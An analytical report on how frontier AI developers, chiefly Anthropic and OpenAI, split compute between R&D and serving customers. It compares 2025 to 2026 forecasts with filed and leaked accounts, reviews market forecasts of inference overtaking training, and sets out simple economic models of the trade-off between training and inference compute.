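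Revenue also outpaced the forecast. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that it took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is nearly two-thirds of what the optimistic case projected for the whole year. The new contracts, however, contain little information about how compute will be split between training, research and serving. Anthropic says only that the Amazon capacity, up to 5 gigawatts, will be used to "train and run Claude".

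### Why Anthropic planned to spend less

Journalists and analysts offer three main explanations: Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses, its chips are cheaper, and it has fewer side projects.

Business customers bring in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so it has few free users to support. Deep News reports that including free users would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 gross margin only from 40% to about 38%, which implies they cost around $90 million. OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion on free users that year. But Anthropic's paying customers are expensive to serve, since a programmer running AI agents all day uses far more computing than someone asking a simple question. On paying customers alone, Anthropic's margin was 40% and OpenAI's was about 66%. Free users can only explain a gap in serving, which is a quarter of the total.

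The customer mix may matter more through its effect on risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that business revenue is less fickle than consumer revenue, so Anthropic can rely on it more when ordering capacity. OpenAI, which has a huge consumer audience, planned in 2025 to spend almost $100 billion on backup capacity. If OpenAI's February total still included that reserve, the reserve would account for nearly a third of the gap between the two budgets.

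Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google help Anthropic, but they save too little to explain a budget almost two-thirds smaller than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion of debt behind Anthropic's five-year lease of more than 1 gigawatt of Google's chips. Repaying that debt over five years at about 6% interest would take some $8 billion a year. The data centres for these chips carry about $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts, which adds roughly $1.6 billion a year per gigawatt if their owners repay it over ten years at 7.75%, the rate at one of the sites. The total is close to $10 billion a year per gigawatt, before electricity and the owners' profit. OpenAI paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt in 2025, so the saving is a quarter at most. Nor did these chips keep serving cheap in 2025, when Anthropic's inference costs on Google's and Amazon's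 servers were 23% above its projections.

According to the Journal, Anthropic avoids image and video generation, which need much more computing. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's video app, Sora, cost about $250 million to run in 2025, or around 3% of OpenAI's inference spending. They assumed 330 million ten-second videos at OpenAI's public price of 10 cents a second, then subtracted a profit margin. The estimate excludes the cost of training video models, for which there is no public figure. OpenAI has since shut Sora down, but its planned compute spending has kept rising.

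The remaining difference is how much each company was willing to bet on research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that having too little computing is a bigger and more likely risk for the company than having too much. Amodei worries about having too much. Developers must reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and he pointed out that a company would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and took in $800 billion. Anthropic's contracts of spring 2026 suggest that his caution depended on how much revenue he could count on, and by then he could count on much more.

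### Profit with and without training

Like OpenAI, Anthropic shows investors its profit both with and without training costs. In its best case, it expected a small operating profit in 2026 before training costs. With those costs included, its largest loss would come in 2026 and its first annual profit in 2029, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI on track to burn $85 billion in 2028*, which summarises the Journal's April article.

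Amodei defends this presentation by treating each model as a separate business. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. In the same year, the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses money.

The example has a simple general form. Let each model earn a gross profit of *r* times its training cost, and let each new model cost *g* times as much to train as the last. While the company sells one model and trains the next,

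company's profit = training cost of the current model × (*r* − *g*)

In Amodei's example *r* is 3 and *g* is 10, so the loss is $7 billion. For the company to make money, *g* has to fall below *r*, though training can keep growing. Amodei expects this to happen because compute has been tripling every year and the economy cannot grow that fast. He argues that training will eventually reach the largest scale the economy can pay for, after which each new model will cost about as much as the one before. He gives no date for this, and he expects the industry's revenue to reach trillions of dollars before 2030, which would leave room for a lot more growth first.

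Levelling off would not be enough if *r* were below 1. Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion of gross profit in those four months and had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before, which gives an *r* of 0.4. This understates GPT-5's return, since some of that research will also benefit later models, but it shows how much *r* depends on a model's lifetime. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months. In *AI Models as Standalone P&amp;Ls*, Dubach sees the same danger in open-source competitors, which shorten the time a developer can charge premium prices.

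Margins have improved a great deal since then. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt of capacity, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. But he expects the developers to spend the surplus on more training, which would raise *g* along with *r*.

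Profit excluding training costs is a useful measure of how much a developer's business can contribute to R&D before it needs outside money. It is a poor guide to what the developer could earn by giving up research because, as Amodei says, a company that only served its current models would soon lose its customers.

Amodei also explained how the split comes about, using a deliberately simplified example. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference, and the inference supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. More generally, leaving salaries and other costs aside, a developer is profitable when R&D's share of its compute budget is smaller than its gross margin. Over 2026 to 2029, Anthropic's plan meets that condition, with an R&D share of 56% and a gross margin of about 74%, but OpenAI's does not, with an R&D share of 68%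 and a gross margin of about 60%.

Amodei expects the share to vary, and 50% is not Anthropic's target. He argues only that the share will stay well away from both extremes, because each extra dollar of training improves a model less than the one before, but a developer that stops training falls behind. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that if AI progress is fast and more compute speeds it up, a developer should put more than half into training and forgo the profit.

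Once a developer has bought its capacity, demand determines how that capacity is divided and whether the company makes money. If customers want more than it expected, serving takes compute from research and profit rises. If they want less, researchers get the spare chips and the company loses money. Anthropic's projected operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, which AESOP Academy (2026) describes as including training costs but not stock-based pay, followed an unexpected surge in demand. Zitron suggests in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that Anthropic may have cut back training to free capacity for customers. He offers no direct evidence, but something similar would be expected from Amodei's own account. Such a profit can appear long before training levels off and can vanish when the next data centres open.

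### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other large developers belong to companies with other businesses, and most of what they publish about computing covers the whole company. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta both announced large increases in capital spending in spring 2026. Capital spending is a poor substitute for a compute budget because it pays for buildings and chips that last for years, and the same chips may be used to train models, answer users' questions, choose advertisements or serve cloud customers.

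Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes outside customers' work and serving Gemini models to businesses. The other half covers Google DeepMind's research, Gemini for consumers, and older uses such as recommending videos. Because both halves include serving, the split puts no useful limit on serving's share. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work, including serving its models, takes slightly under half of Google's total.

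Meta divides its computing between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Outside estimates put that split at roughly even in mid-2025, and Epoch AI thinks it has probably shifted towards frontier AI since. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates for Google, Meta and xAI separate frontier AI from other uses, but do not separate training from serving for 2025 or any year through 2030.

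Leasing to competitors has become a third use of SpaceX's chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. In 2026 SpaceX rented Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It is expanding Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents. The rented chips now belong in Anthropic's compute budget, so a forecast that adds up every developer's capacity should count them only once. Dylan Patel expects SpaceX to lease out much more, because Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip and can outbid other developers.

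## How the accounts for 2025 and 2026 compare with the forecasts

Until October 2026, most of what outsiders knew about Anthropic's compute budget came from leaks. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 have leaked.

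### Anthropic's compute expense

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter, it spent $9.863 billion and had revenue of $16.956 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which cites the amendment. It spent more on compute in that quarter than in the first half of the year, and more than in all of 2025.

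Anthropic's 2025 compute cost comes to about $7.4 billion, some 9% above the $6.8 billion in earlier press reports. This total adds Sacra's figure of $4.381 billion for the first nine months to an estimate of about $3 billion for the last quarter. The estimate is the quarter's revenue, about $2.04 billion, divided by revenue per dollar of compute, which Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives as both 67 cents and a ratio of 0.69. "Infrastructure" may include a few things that a cloud bill doesn't.

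The expense covers training as well as serving, as Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, points out. Sacra does not divide it between cost of revenue and research, and warns that the ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin. But the margin method applied earlier to OpenAI gives a serving share for any assumed gross margin:

serving share = (1 − gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute expense

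The table applies this to three possible margins. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute expense | Serving share at a 60% margin | At 70% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | ~3.4 | 56% | 42% | 21% |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | ~5.6 | 83% | 62% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 69% | 52% | 26% |
| Nine months | 33.2 | 18.8 | 71% | 53% | 27% |

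Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That estimate now looks too low. A 44% margin implies direct costs of $6.5 billion, but Anthropic's entire compute expense, including training, was less than $5.6 billion. Direct costs also include some non-compute expenses, such as the cut that cloud companies take when they sell Claude. Even if that cut was 11% of revenue, as Anthropic had forecast, a 44% margin would leave less than $0.4 billion for R&D compute in the quarter.

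Other evidence suggests a higher margin. An anonymous investment memo from Galileo Research (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% by the spring. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its gross margin to reach 77% by 2028. A margin of 70% is therefore a reasonable but uncertain working assumption. The title of Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, mentions a much higher margin without defining it. If 85% is the gross margin, serving took only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute.

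Anthropic forecast that it would spend $12 billion on training and about $7 billion on serving in 2026, so serving would take 37% of the total. Given its revenue and compute expense in the first nine months, serving would have stayed at 37% only if the gross margin was 79%. Serving therefore took a larger share than forecast, unless Anthropic's margin had already passed the level it expected for 2028.

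### Contracts worth $895 billion

News reports of the October prospectus gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027 and another $125 billion to $150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, and The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* gave a similar figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both put the total at about $800 billion.

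The totals differ because Anthropic left the overall figure blank in its original filing, so each writer had to decide which agreements to add up. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing puts purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That total includes short-term contracts, leases that have not started and deals signed after September. The commitment to Google's cloud alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

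Anthropic probably signed the $417 billion of contracts after 31 December 2025, the date Forlini gives for them. In February 2026, it still expected to spend only about $180 billion on compute through 2029.

About half of the $895.4 billion falls after 2030. Sacra reports that Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026. The other $378 billion falls between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. The February forecast averaged $45 billion a year through 2029, so Anthropic has contracted for much more than it planned nine months earlier.

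Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to cover those commitments while keeping compute at 58% of revenue, its third-quarter level. Its optimistic case reached only $148 billion in 2029. Sacra estimates Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October 2026, so the required growth is large but much slower than the company's growth so far.

### OpenAI's audited accounts and 2026 spending

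OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Microsoft received about 81% of the cost of revenue and close to half of all costs.

These proportions help separate spending on serving from spending on R&D. Research and development cost $19.18 billion and sales and marketing $5.73 billion, which leaves $9.1 billion for cost of revenue and administration together. The 81% of cost of revenue that went to Microsoft was therefore at most $7.4 billion. Sales and marketing included $0.5 billion for Microsoft. The rest of the $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft, at least $9.3 billion, must have been almost entirely for R&D.

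On these figures, serving was at most 46% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft. If the $17.2 billion includes Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, about $2.6 billion, and OpenAI books that share as a cost of revenue, serving was at most 36% of the remaining $14.6 billion. Epoch AI's roughly even division of OpenAI's 2025 compute may therefore overstate serving somewhat, unless OpenAI used other cloud companies mainly to serve customers or booked some of the computing for free users under research.

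There are no audited figures for 2026 yet. Brockman testified to compute spending of about $50 billion, 8% above the $46 billion implied by OpenAI's February forecast. Cash burn for the year is about $45 billion, compared with $25 billion in the February forecast. The extra compute spending explains only about a fifth of that $20 billion difference. Lower revenue, higher costs elsewhere or advance payments for future capacity must account for the rest.

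### How far the forecasts missed

The table compares Anthropic's results with its annual forecasts, in billions of dollars. It assumes that fourth-quarter revenue and compute equal the third quarter's, which is cautious given the contracts about to start, and that gross margin is 70%.

| Forecast | When made | Forecast amount | Outcome or latest estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 revenue, optimistic case | December 2025 | up to 18 | ~50 | +179% |
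| Anthropic's 2026 compute | early 2026 | ~19 | ~29 | +51% |
| of which serving | early 2026 | ~7 | ~15 | +115% |
| of which R&D compute | early 2026 | 12 | ~14 | +13% |
| OpenAI's 2025 R&D compute | early 2025 | ~7 | at least 9.3 | at least +33% |
| OpenAI's 2026 compute | February 2026 | ~46 | ~50 | +8% |
| OpenAI's 2026 cash burn | February 2026 | 25 | ~45 | +80% |

Anthropic's revenue forecast was the furthest off, even though it came from the optimistic case. Forecasts made during the year were closer but still low. Futurum Group reports that in spring 2026 the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. The results were $11.6 billion and $974 million. Anthropic also expected annualised revenue to pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Sacra puts the July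 figure at $65 billion.

At the 70% margin, Anthropic's R&D compute is close to its forecast and serving is more than twice its forecast, which raises the serving share from 37% to 53%. The split between R&D and serving is much less certain than the total. At a 60% margin, serving would be nearly three times its forecast and R&D compute would be 28% below its forecast. At 85%, serving would be close to its forecast and R&D compute would be 76% above.

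Because of better efficiency, the extra revenue did not require a proportionate increase in computing. Anthropic had forecast about 95 cents of revenue per dollar of compute in 2026 but collected $1.77 per dollar over the first nine months. The improvement could come from a lower cost of serving each customer or from spreading a given research budget over more sales. The ratio alone does not distinguish between them.

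The misses had opposite effects on the two companies' cash. At the end of 2025, Anthropic did not expect positive cash flow before 2028, yet Tully reports free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, after capital spending of only $482 million. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) attributes this to revenue growing faster than spending. OpenAI burned more cash than it had forecast.

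OpenAI's early forecast for 2025 underestimated R&D compute, but its third-quarter forecast of over $9 billion was consistent with the accounts. The split for 2026 remains unclear. The February forecast implied a serving share of 31%. That share would be 36% if all of the extra compute spending went to serving, or 29% if it all went to R&D.

### When chips run short

A developer with more customers than capacity can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer, potentially more expensive compute elsewhere, according to Rolfes, an analyst, in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. It can also take chips from its own researchers, which is quick and avoids turning away revenue.

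Anthropic may have done some of this in the first half of 2026. If its gross margin was 70%, it spent about $2 billion on R&D compute in the first quarter and $2.1 billion in the second, while its revenue more than doubled. Its forecast for the year averaged $3 billion a quarter. This would fit Zitron's suspicion that Anthropic had cut back training. But if the margin was 78%, second-quarter spending was in line with the forecast, so the accounts do not show whether Anthropic cut back.

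Anthropic ended the shortage in the third quarter by buying short-term capacity. According to the amendment, as quoted by Rijo, the quarter's operating loss came mainly from $5 billion of short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for matching donations. The short-term capacity made up half of the compute expense and cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

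The premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity is not public, but the fall in revenue per dollar of compute, from $2.08 to $1.72, gives a rough sense of its size. If all of the short-term capacity was new and cost about 50% more than ordinary contracts, the higher price alone would explain the fall. If the premium was smaller, Anthropic must also have used more computing for each dollar of revenue, whether for research or for customers. Lower customer prices also contributed. Sacra reports that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

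The loss overstates the damage. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter and compute expense by $4.3 billion, so the business had about $1.1 billion more left after paying for compute. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If much of the extra revenue depended on the expensive capacity, buying it was still better than refusing customers.

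Anthropic's R&D compute probably rose too, once the company could rent enough chips. If the 70% margin held, R&D compute more than doubled to $4.8 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic used all of the expensive capacity for customers and paid 50% extra for it, the margin would have fallen to about 60% and R&D compute would have risen to about $3.1 billion.

Cutting R&D compute is at best a temporary solution. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A developer that cut research sharply for half a year would soon be selling mostly older models. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second, and Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to its models comparing less well with competitors' for a time. A developer can therefore postpone only part of the research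 in its R&D budget.

### When customers or money run short

Contracts have the opposite effect when demand is weak. Tully reports that $441 billion of the $630 billion he counted, about 70%, is non-cancellable. Customers have committed to much less. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise at the end of September, while $69.8 billion of its own commitments fall in the following year. Kahn warns that these fixed costs could put heavy pressure on margins if demand slows (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

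If the whole $69.8 billion buys computing for the year, revenue stays at October's annual rate of $80 billion, and serving costs 30% of revenue, serving would take $24 billion, or 34% of the budget. That would leave $46 billion for researchers. Revenue would have to reach about $121 billion for the serving share to stay at 52%. Some of the commitments may pay for equipment that lasts longer than a year, which would leave less for researchers.

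A shortage of money affects future contracts before it affects chips already under contract. Short-term rentals are the easiest to give up, because a developer can let them expire. The next easiest are later commitments that Anthropic has not signed or can still cancel. Moving chips from research to serving saves no money if Anthropic must pay for them anyway, and it raises revenue only if customers are waiting for capacity.

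Funding became harder to get in late 2026. Hobart attributes a sell-off in AI-related stocks partly to some companies spending too aggressively. Tully had expected Anthropic's share sale to raise another $100 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Tully's expectation may have been too high, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much markets tightened.

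Even the smaller amount would not force Anthropic to cut research soon. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice its commitments for the next 12 months, and its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year. Financing the larger commitments after that is harder. Forlini reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips to Anthropic, could provide $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Epoch AI explains that lenders would ordinarily charge a young company more, but Broadcom and Google lower the cost by agreeing to absorb part of the losses if borrowers stop paying. This support helps a developer get chips but does not give it cash to spend elsewhere.

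OpenAI is more exposed because investors pay for most of its research. In the reconstruction of its February forecast, 2026 revenue of $30 billion covers about $14 billion of serving and $9 billion of other costs, which leaves less than $7 billion of the $32 billion planned for R&D compute. Parekh expects OpenAI to go public only in 2027, so until then it must get the rest from private investors, lenders and suppliers. If they provided less, revenue could still cover serving, and most of any cut in compute spending would have to come from R&D.

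## Forecasts for all AI data centres

The claim that inference will dominate AI computing by 2030 usually rests on market forecasts rather than developers' own plans. Consultancies, analysts and property firms produce these forecasts for the people who build, finance and lease data centres. The forecasts cover every company that runs AI, not just the frontier developers.

### When inference overtakes training

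McKinsey's *The future AI workload*, a chart from an article of December 2025, projects worldwide demand for data-centre power in gigawatts.

| Workload | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inference | 20.9 | 93.3 | 35% |
| AI training | 23.1 | 62.2 | 22% |
| Non-AI | 38.3 | 63.5 | 11% |
| Total | 82.3 | 219.0 | 22% |

Inference's share of AI power rises from 47% to 60%. Training's share falls, but its power use still grows 2.7-fold, and its computing grows by more because newer chips do more work per watt. McKinsey says inference will surpass training "by 2030", but at these growth rates it would do so in about 2026.

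The figures come from McKinsey's own Data Center Demand Model, and the chart does not define training. The text contrasts "one-time model training" with sustained inference, and "one-time" fits a final training run better than the experiments around it. It is unclear where the demand model counts reinforcement learning or synthetic data. The total is also uncertain. The chart adds about 112 gigawatts of AI demand in five years, while the lowest of three scenarios in a McKinsey article on investment adds 78.

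In *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026), the technology research firm ABI Research forecasts that inference will overtake training much later, by 2033. It expects inference to use more than 45 gigawatts in 2035 and training more than 35. The firm expects inference growth to accelerate from 2030, when cheaper output and better models make more business uses worthwhile. ABI counts fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, as training.

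ABI's forecast also covers a narrower market. It counts "external workloads", which apparently means work that cloud companies do for outside customers. ABI Research's *AI Cloud Workloads Market Data Overview* (2026) lists the operators as large and second-tier cloud companies, specialist AI clouds and national "sovereign" clouds. If this reading is right, the forecast includes the research that OpenAI and Anthropic do on rented chips but leaves out the inference that Google and Meta run for their own products. That would raise training's share and may explain part of the seven-year gap between ABI's forecast and McKinsey's.

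Two other forecasts have inference overtaking training earlier than ABI does. Futurum (2026), which measures spending on what it calls AI platforms infrastructure, puts the crossover in 2025 and expects inference to take $106.8 billion of a $149 billion market in 2030. OpenAI alone would spend roughly $190 billion on compute that year, going by its February forecast, so Futurum's category must exclude much of what frontier developers buy. JLL, a property company, says in its *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* that inference could overtake training in 2027.

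| Forecaster | Unit | Market covered | Inference passes training | Inference share of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurum | dollars | AI platforms infrastructure | 2025 | 72% in 2030 |
| McKinsey | gigawatts | all data centres | about 2026, from its growth rates | 60% in 2030 |
| JLL | workloads | all data centres | 2027 | not given |
| ABI Research | gigawatts | cloud companies' outside customers | by 2033 | about 56% in 2035 |

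Forecasters disagree about how much AI computing there is today. In McKinsey's figures, AI accounts for 53% of data-centre demand in 2025, while JLL puts it at about a quarter of workloads. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. At the efficiency of recent Nvidia chips, those would need about 17 gigawatts before cooling, compared with McKinsey's 44 gigawatts for AI. McKinsey's category may include AI work on older or ordinary hardware, or capacity that companies wanted but did not yet have. Whatever the reason, a split of McKinsey's total does not show how the chips Epoch AI counts are divided.

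### The 5% figure

News reports in May 2026 credited Epoch AI with a very different projection, in which training stays at about 5% of AI computing. One of these reports, Value the Markets' *The Future of AI*, adds that inference has historically taken 60% to 80% of computing in real-world use. That leaves 15% to 35% of computing unaccounted for, which suggests that the 5% covers only part of what developers do besides inference.

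The closest figure in Epoch AI's own work appears to be in a footnote to *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025. According to the footnote, a single frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. This figure excludes all other training runs and all experiments.

The footnote also contradicts a steady share. Epoch AI expected installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year and the computing used in frontier training runs to grow four- to fivefold, and it concluded that a single run could take a larger share of capacity. If all the growth in training runs came from using more chips at once rather than running for longer, the share would roughly double each year and pass 5% in the autumn of 2026. The 5% in the news reports could be an update of the 2.5%, but then it would be wrong to call the share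 steady.

The figure cannot include all R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to R&D. OpenAI's R&D alone would therefore have used 5% to 7.5% of the world total.

The single-run reading fits what is known about OpenAI. A run using 2.5% of the world's capacity would occupy between a sixth and a quarter of OpenAI's chips. If it lasted three months, it would take 4% to 6% of a year's computing, not far from the 7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget that went into final training runs. (The comparison ignores growth in OpenAI's fleet during the year.)

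The 5% covers only one training run, so it doesn't show that developers will use 95% of their compute to serve customers. It is also consistent with McKinsey's 40% for training in 2030, which counts everyone's training.

### Who uses the world's AI computing

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, so finding the frontier developers' share requires estimating how much each developer uses.

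Epoch AI published such estimates in September 2026, in H100 equivalents for December 2025. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
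| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Their share of the world total is harder to estimate because not all chips sold are in use. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers would have 38% of the first total and 51% of the second, so Epoch AI's judgement that they "probably" had less than half depends on how quickly data centres install their chips.

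The rest of the world's AI chips run other companies' products. Epoch AI's list of likely uses includes less advanced language models, open-weight models, image and audio generation, biology, robotics and the systems that recommend posts and videos. Many of these companies can use a model that somebody else trained, or train a small one, and then run it for millions of people. They probably use most of their computing for inference, even if the frontier developers do not.

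A hypothetical example shows how far the leading developers' split between R&D and inference can differ from the split across all AI computing. In it, inference takes 70% of all AI computing, and the leading developers use 40% of the total and put 60% of their share into R&D. The table gives each part as a percentage of all AI computing.

| | Inference | Training and other R&D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
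| Leading developers | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| World | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Everyone else then spends 90% of their computing on inference, which is quite plausible for companies that mostly run finished models. Applying the 70% inference share directly to the developers would put their R&D share at 30%, half the true value of 60%.

The market-wide figure does set an upper limit. The developers cannot do more R&D than all the training and R&D in the world, so

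developers' R&D share ≤ (1 − market inference share) ÷ developers' share of all AI computing

If inference accounts for 70% of all AI computing, training and research can take up at most 75% of the developers' computing when the developers use 40% of the total, 60% when they use half and 37.5% when they use 80%. The market forecasts therefore put only a loose limit on the training and research share today, but the limit would be much tighter if a few developers came to use most of the world's chips.

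That could happen before 2030. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Leading developers' recent growth has matched or exceeded that pace. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) also estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, while *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the computing power the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Each dollar also buys more computing power over time, so both companies' capacity should be growing faster than their spending.

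If the developers did reach 80% by 2030 and McKinsey's 60% for inference proved right, R&D could take at most half of their computing. OpenAI's February forecast implies about the same R&D share for 2030, so the two forecasts would barely conflict even then.

The limit also assumes that forecasters count all R&D compute as training, including internal inference. If a third of the developers' R&D compute were internal inference and forecasters counted it as inference, the limit would rise from 50% to 75%.

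### Capacity to run AI agents

Epoch AI estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models, so the estimate does not show that customers are using a larger share of the chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Memory and communication matter especially for agents. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations strain a chip's fast memory because the system has to store working data on everything that came before.

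Arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, and the rest of the increase, a factor of about 1.8, came from chips that run agents better for a given arithmetic capacity. The estimate therefore describes what the world's chips could do if they were running agents. It does not cover how many chips are running agents, or whether those agents are used by customers or by the developers themselves.

These estimates depend heavily on the task. Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that if all of the newest Nvidia chips served one large open-weight model, they could produce 20 billion tokens (word fragments) a second for short requests and 500 million for the long requests typical of agents, a fortyfold difference. It also found that this capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

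Epoch AI could estimate demand only roughly, from proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes and the heaviest use by software engineers. These suggested 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. The supply and demand ranges overlap, so chips could already have been either scarce or plentiful in May 2026. Token counts also combine large and small models. If users move to smaller models, token counts can rise tenfold while the computing needed rises much less.

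The share of chips used for serving depends on how fast customers' demand for agents' work grows relative to the developer's capacity to run agents. Suppose a developer uses 30% of its chips for serving, and its capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold in a year. If demand grows tenfold over that year, the developer will need 65% of its chips for serving. If demand only triples, it will need less than 20%, and the rest will be free for research.

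More efficient chips make AI agents cheaper to run, which increases their use, though nobody knows by how much. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of fast memory to estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. It is still an open question whether customers have that much work for them at a price that covers the chips. If they don't, a developer with spare capacity can still use the agents for research.

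## Economic models of the best split

The compute needed to serve customers also depends on how a developer improves its models' answers. It can train a better model or use more compute for each answer from an existing one. Each approach can partly replace the other, so for any given budget some mix of the two gives the best results.

### Trading training for inference

A model often answers better if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, or if it produces many answers and a checker picks the best. Both methods use more inference compute. A developer can also use more training compute to reduce inference compute, by training a small model for much longer than usual until it matches a larger one.

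Villalobos and Atkinson, in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), compared several of these techniques. As a rule of thumb, they expected each one to cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten and to increase the other by somewhat more. For example, producing many answers and filtering them cut training compute by a factor of ten but required about 30 times more inference compute. Combining techniques could shift the balance between training and inference by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

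In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil uses this rule to argue for roughly equal shares. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training, it can get answers of the same quality with a tenth as much for inference. Its total falls from 101 units to 20, with 10 for each use. A similar swap saves compute whenever one use takes much more than the other.

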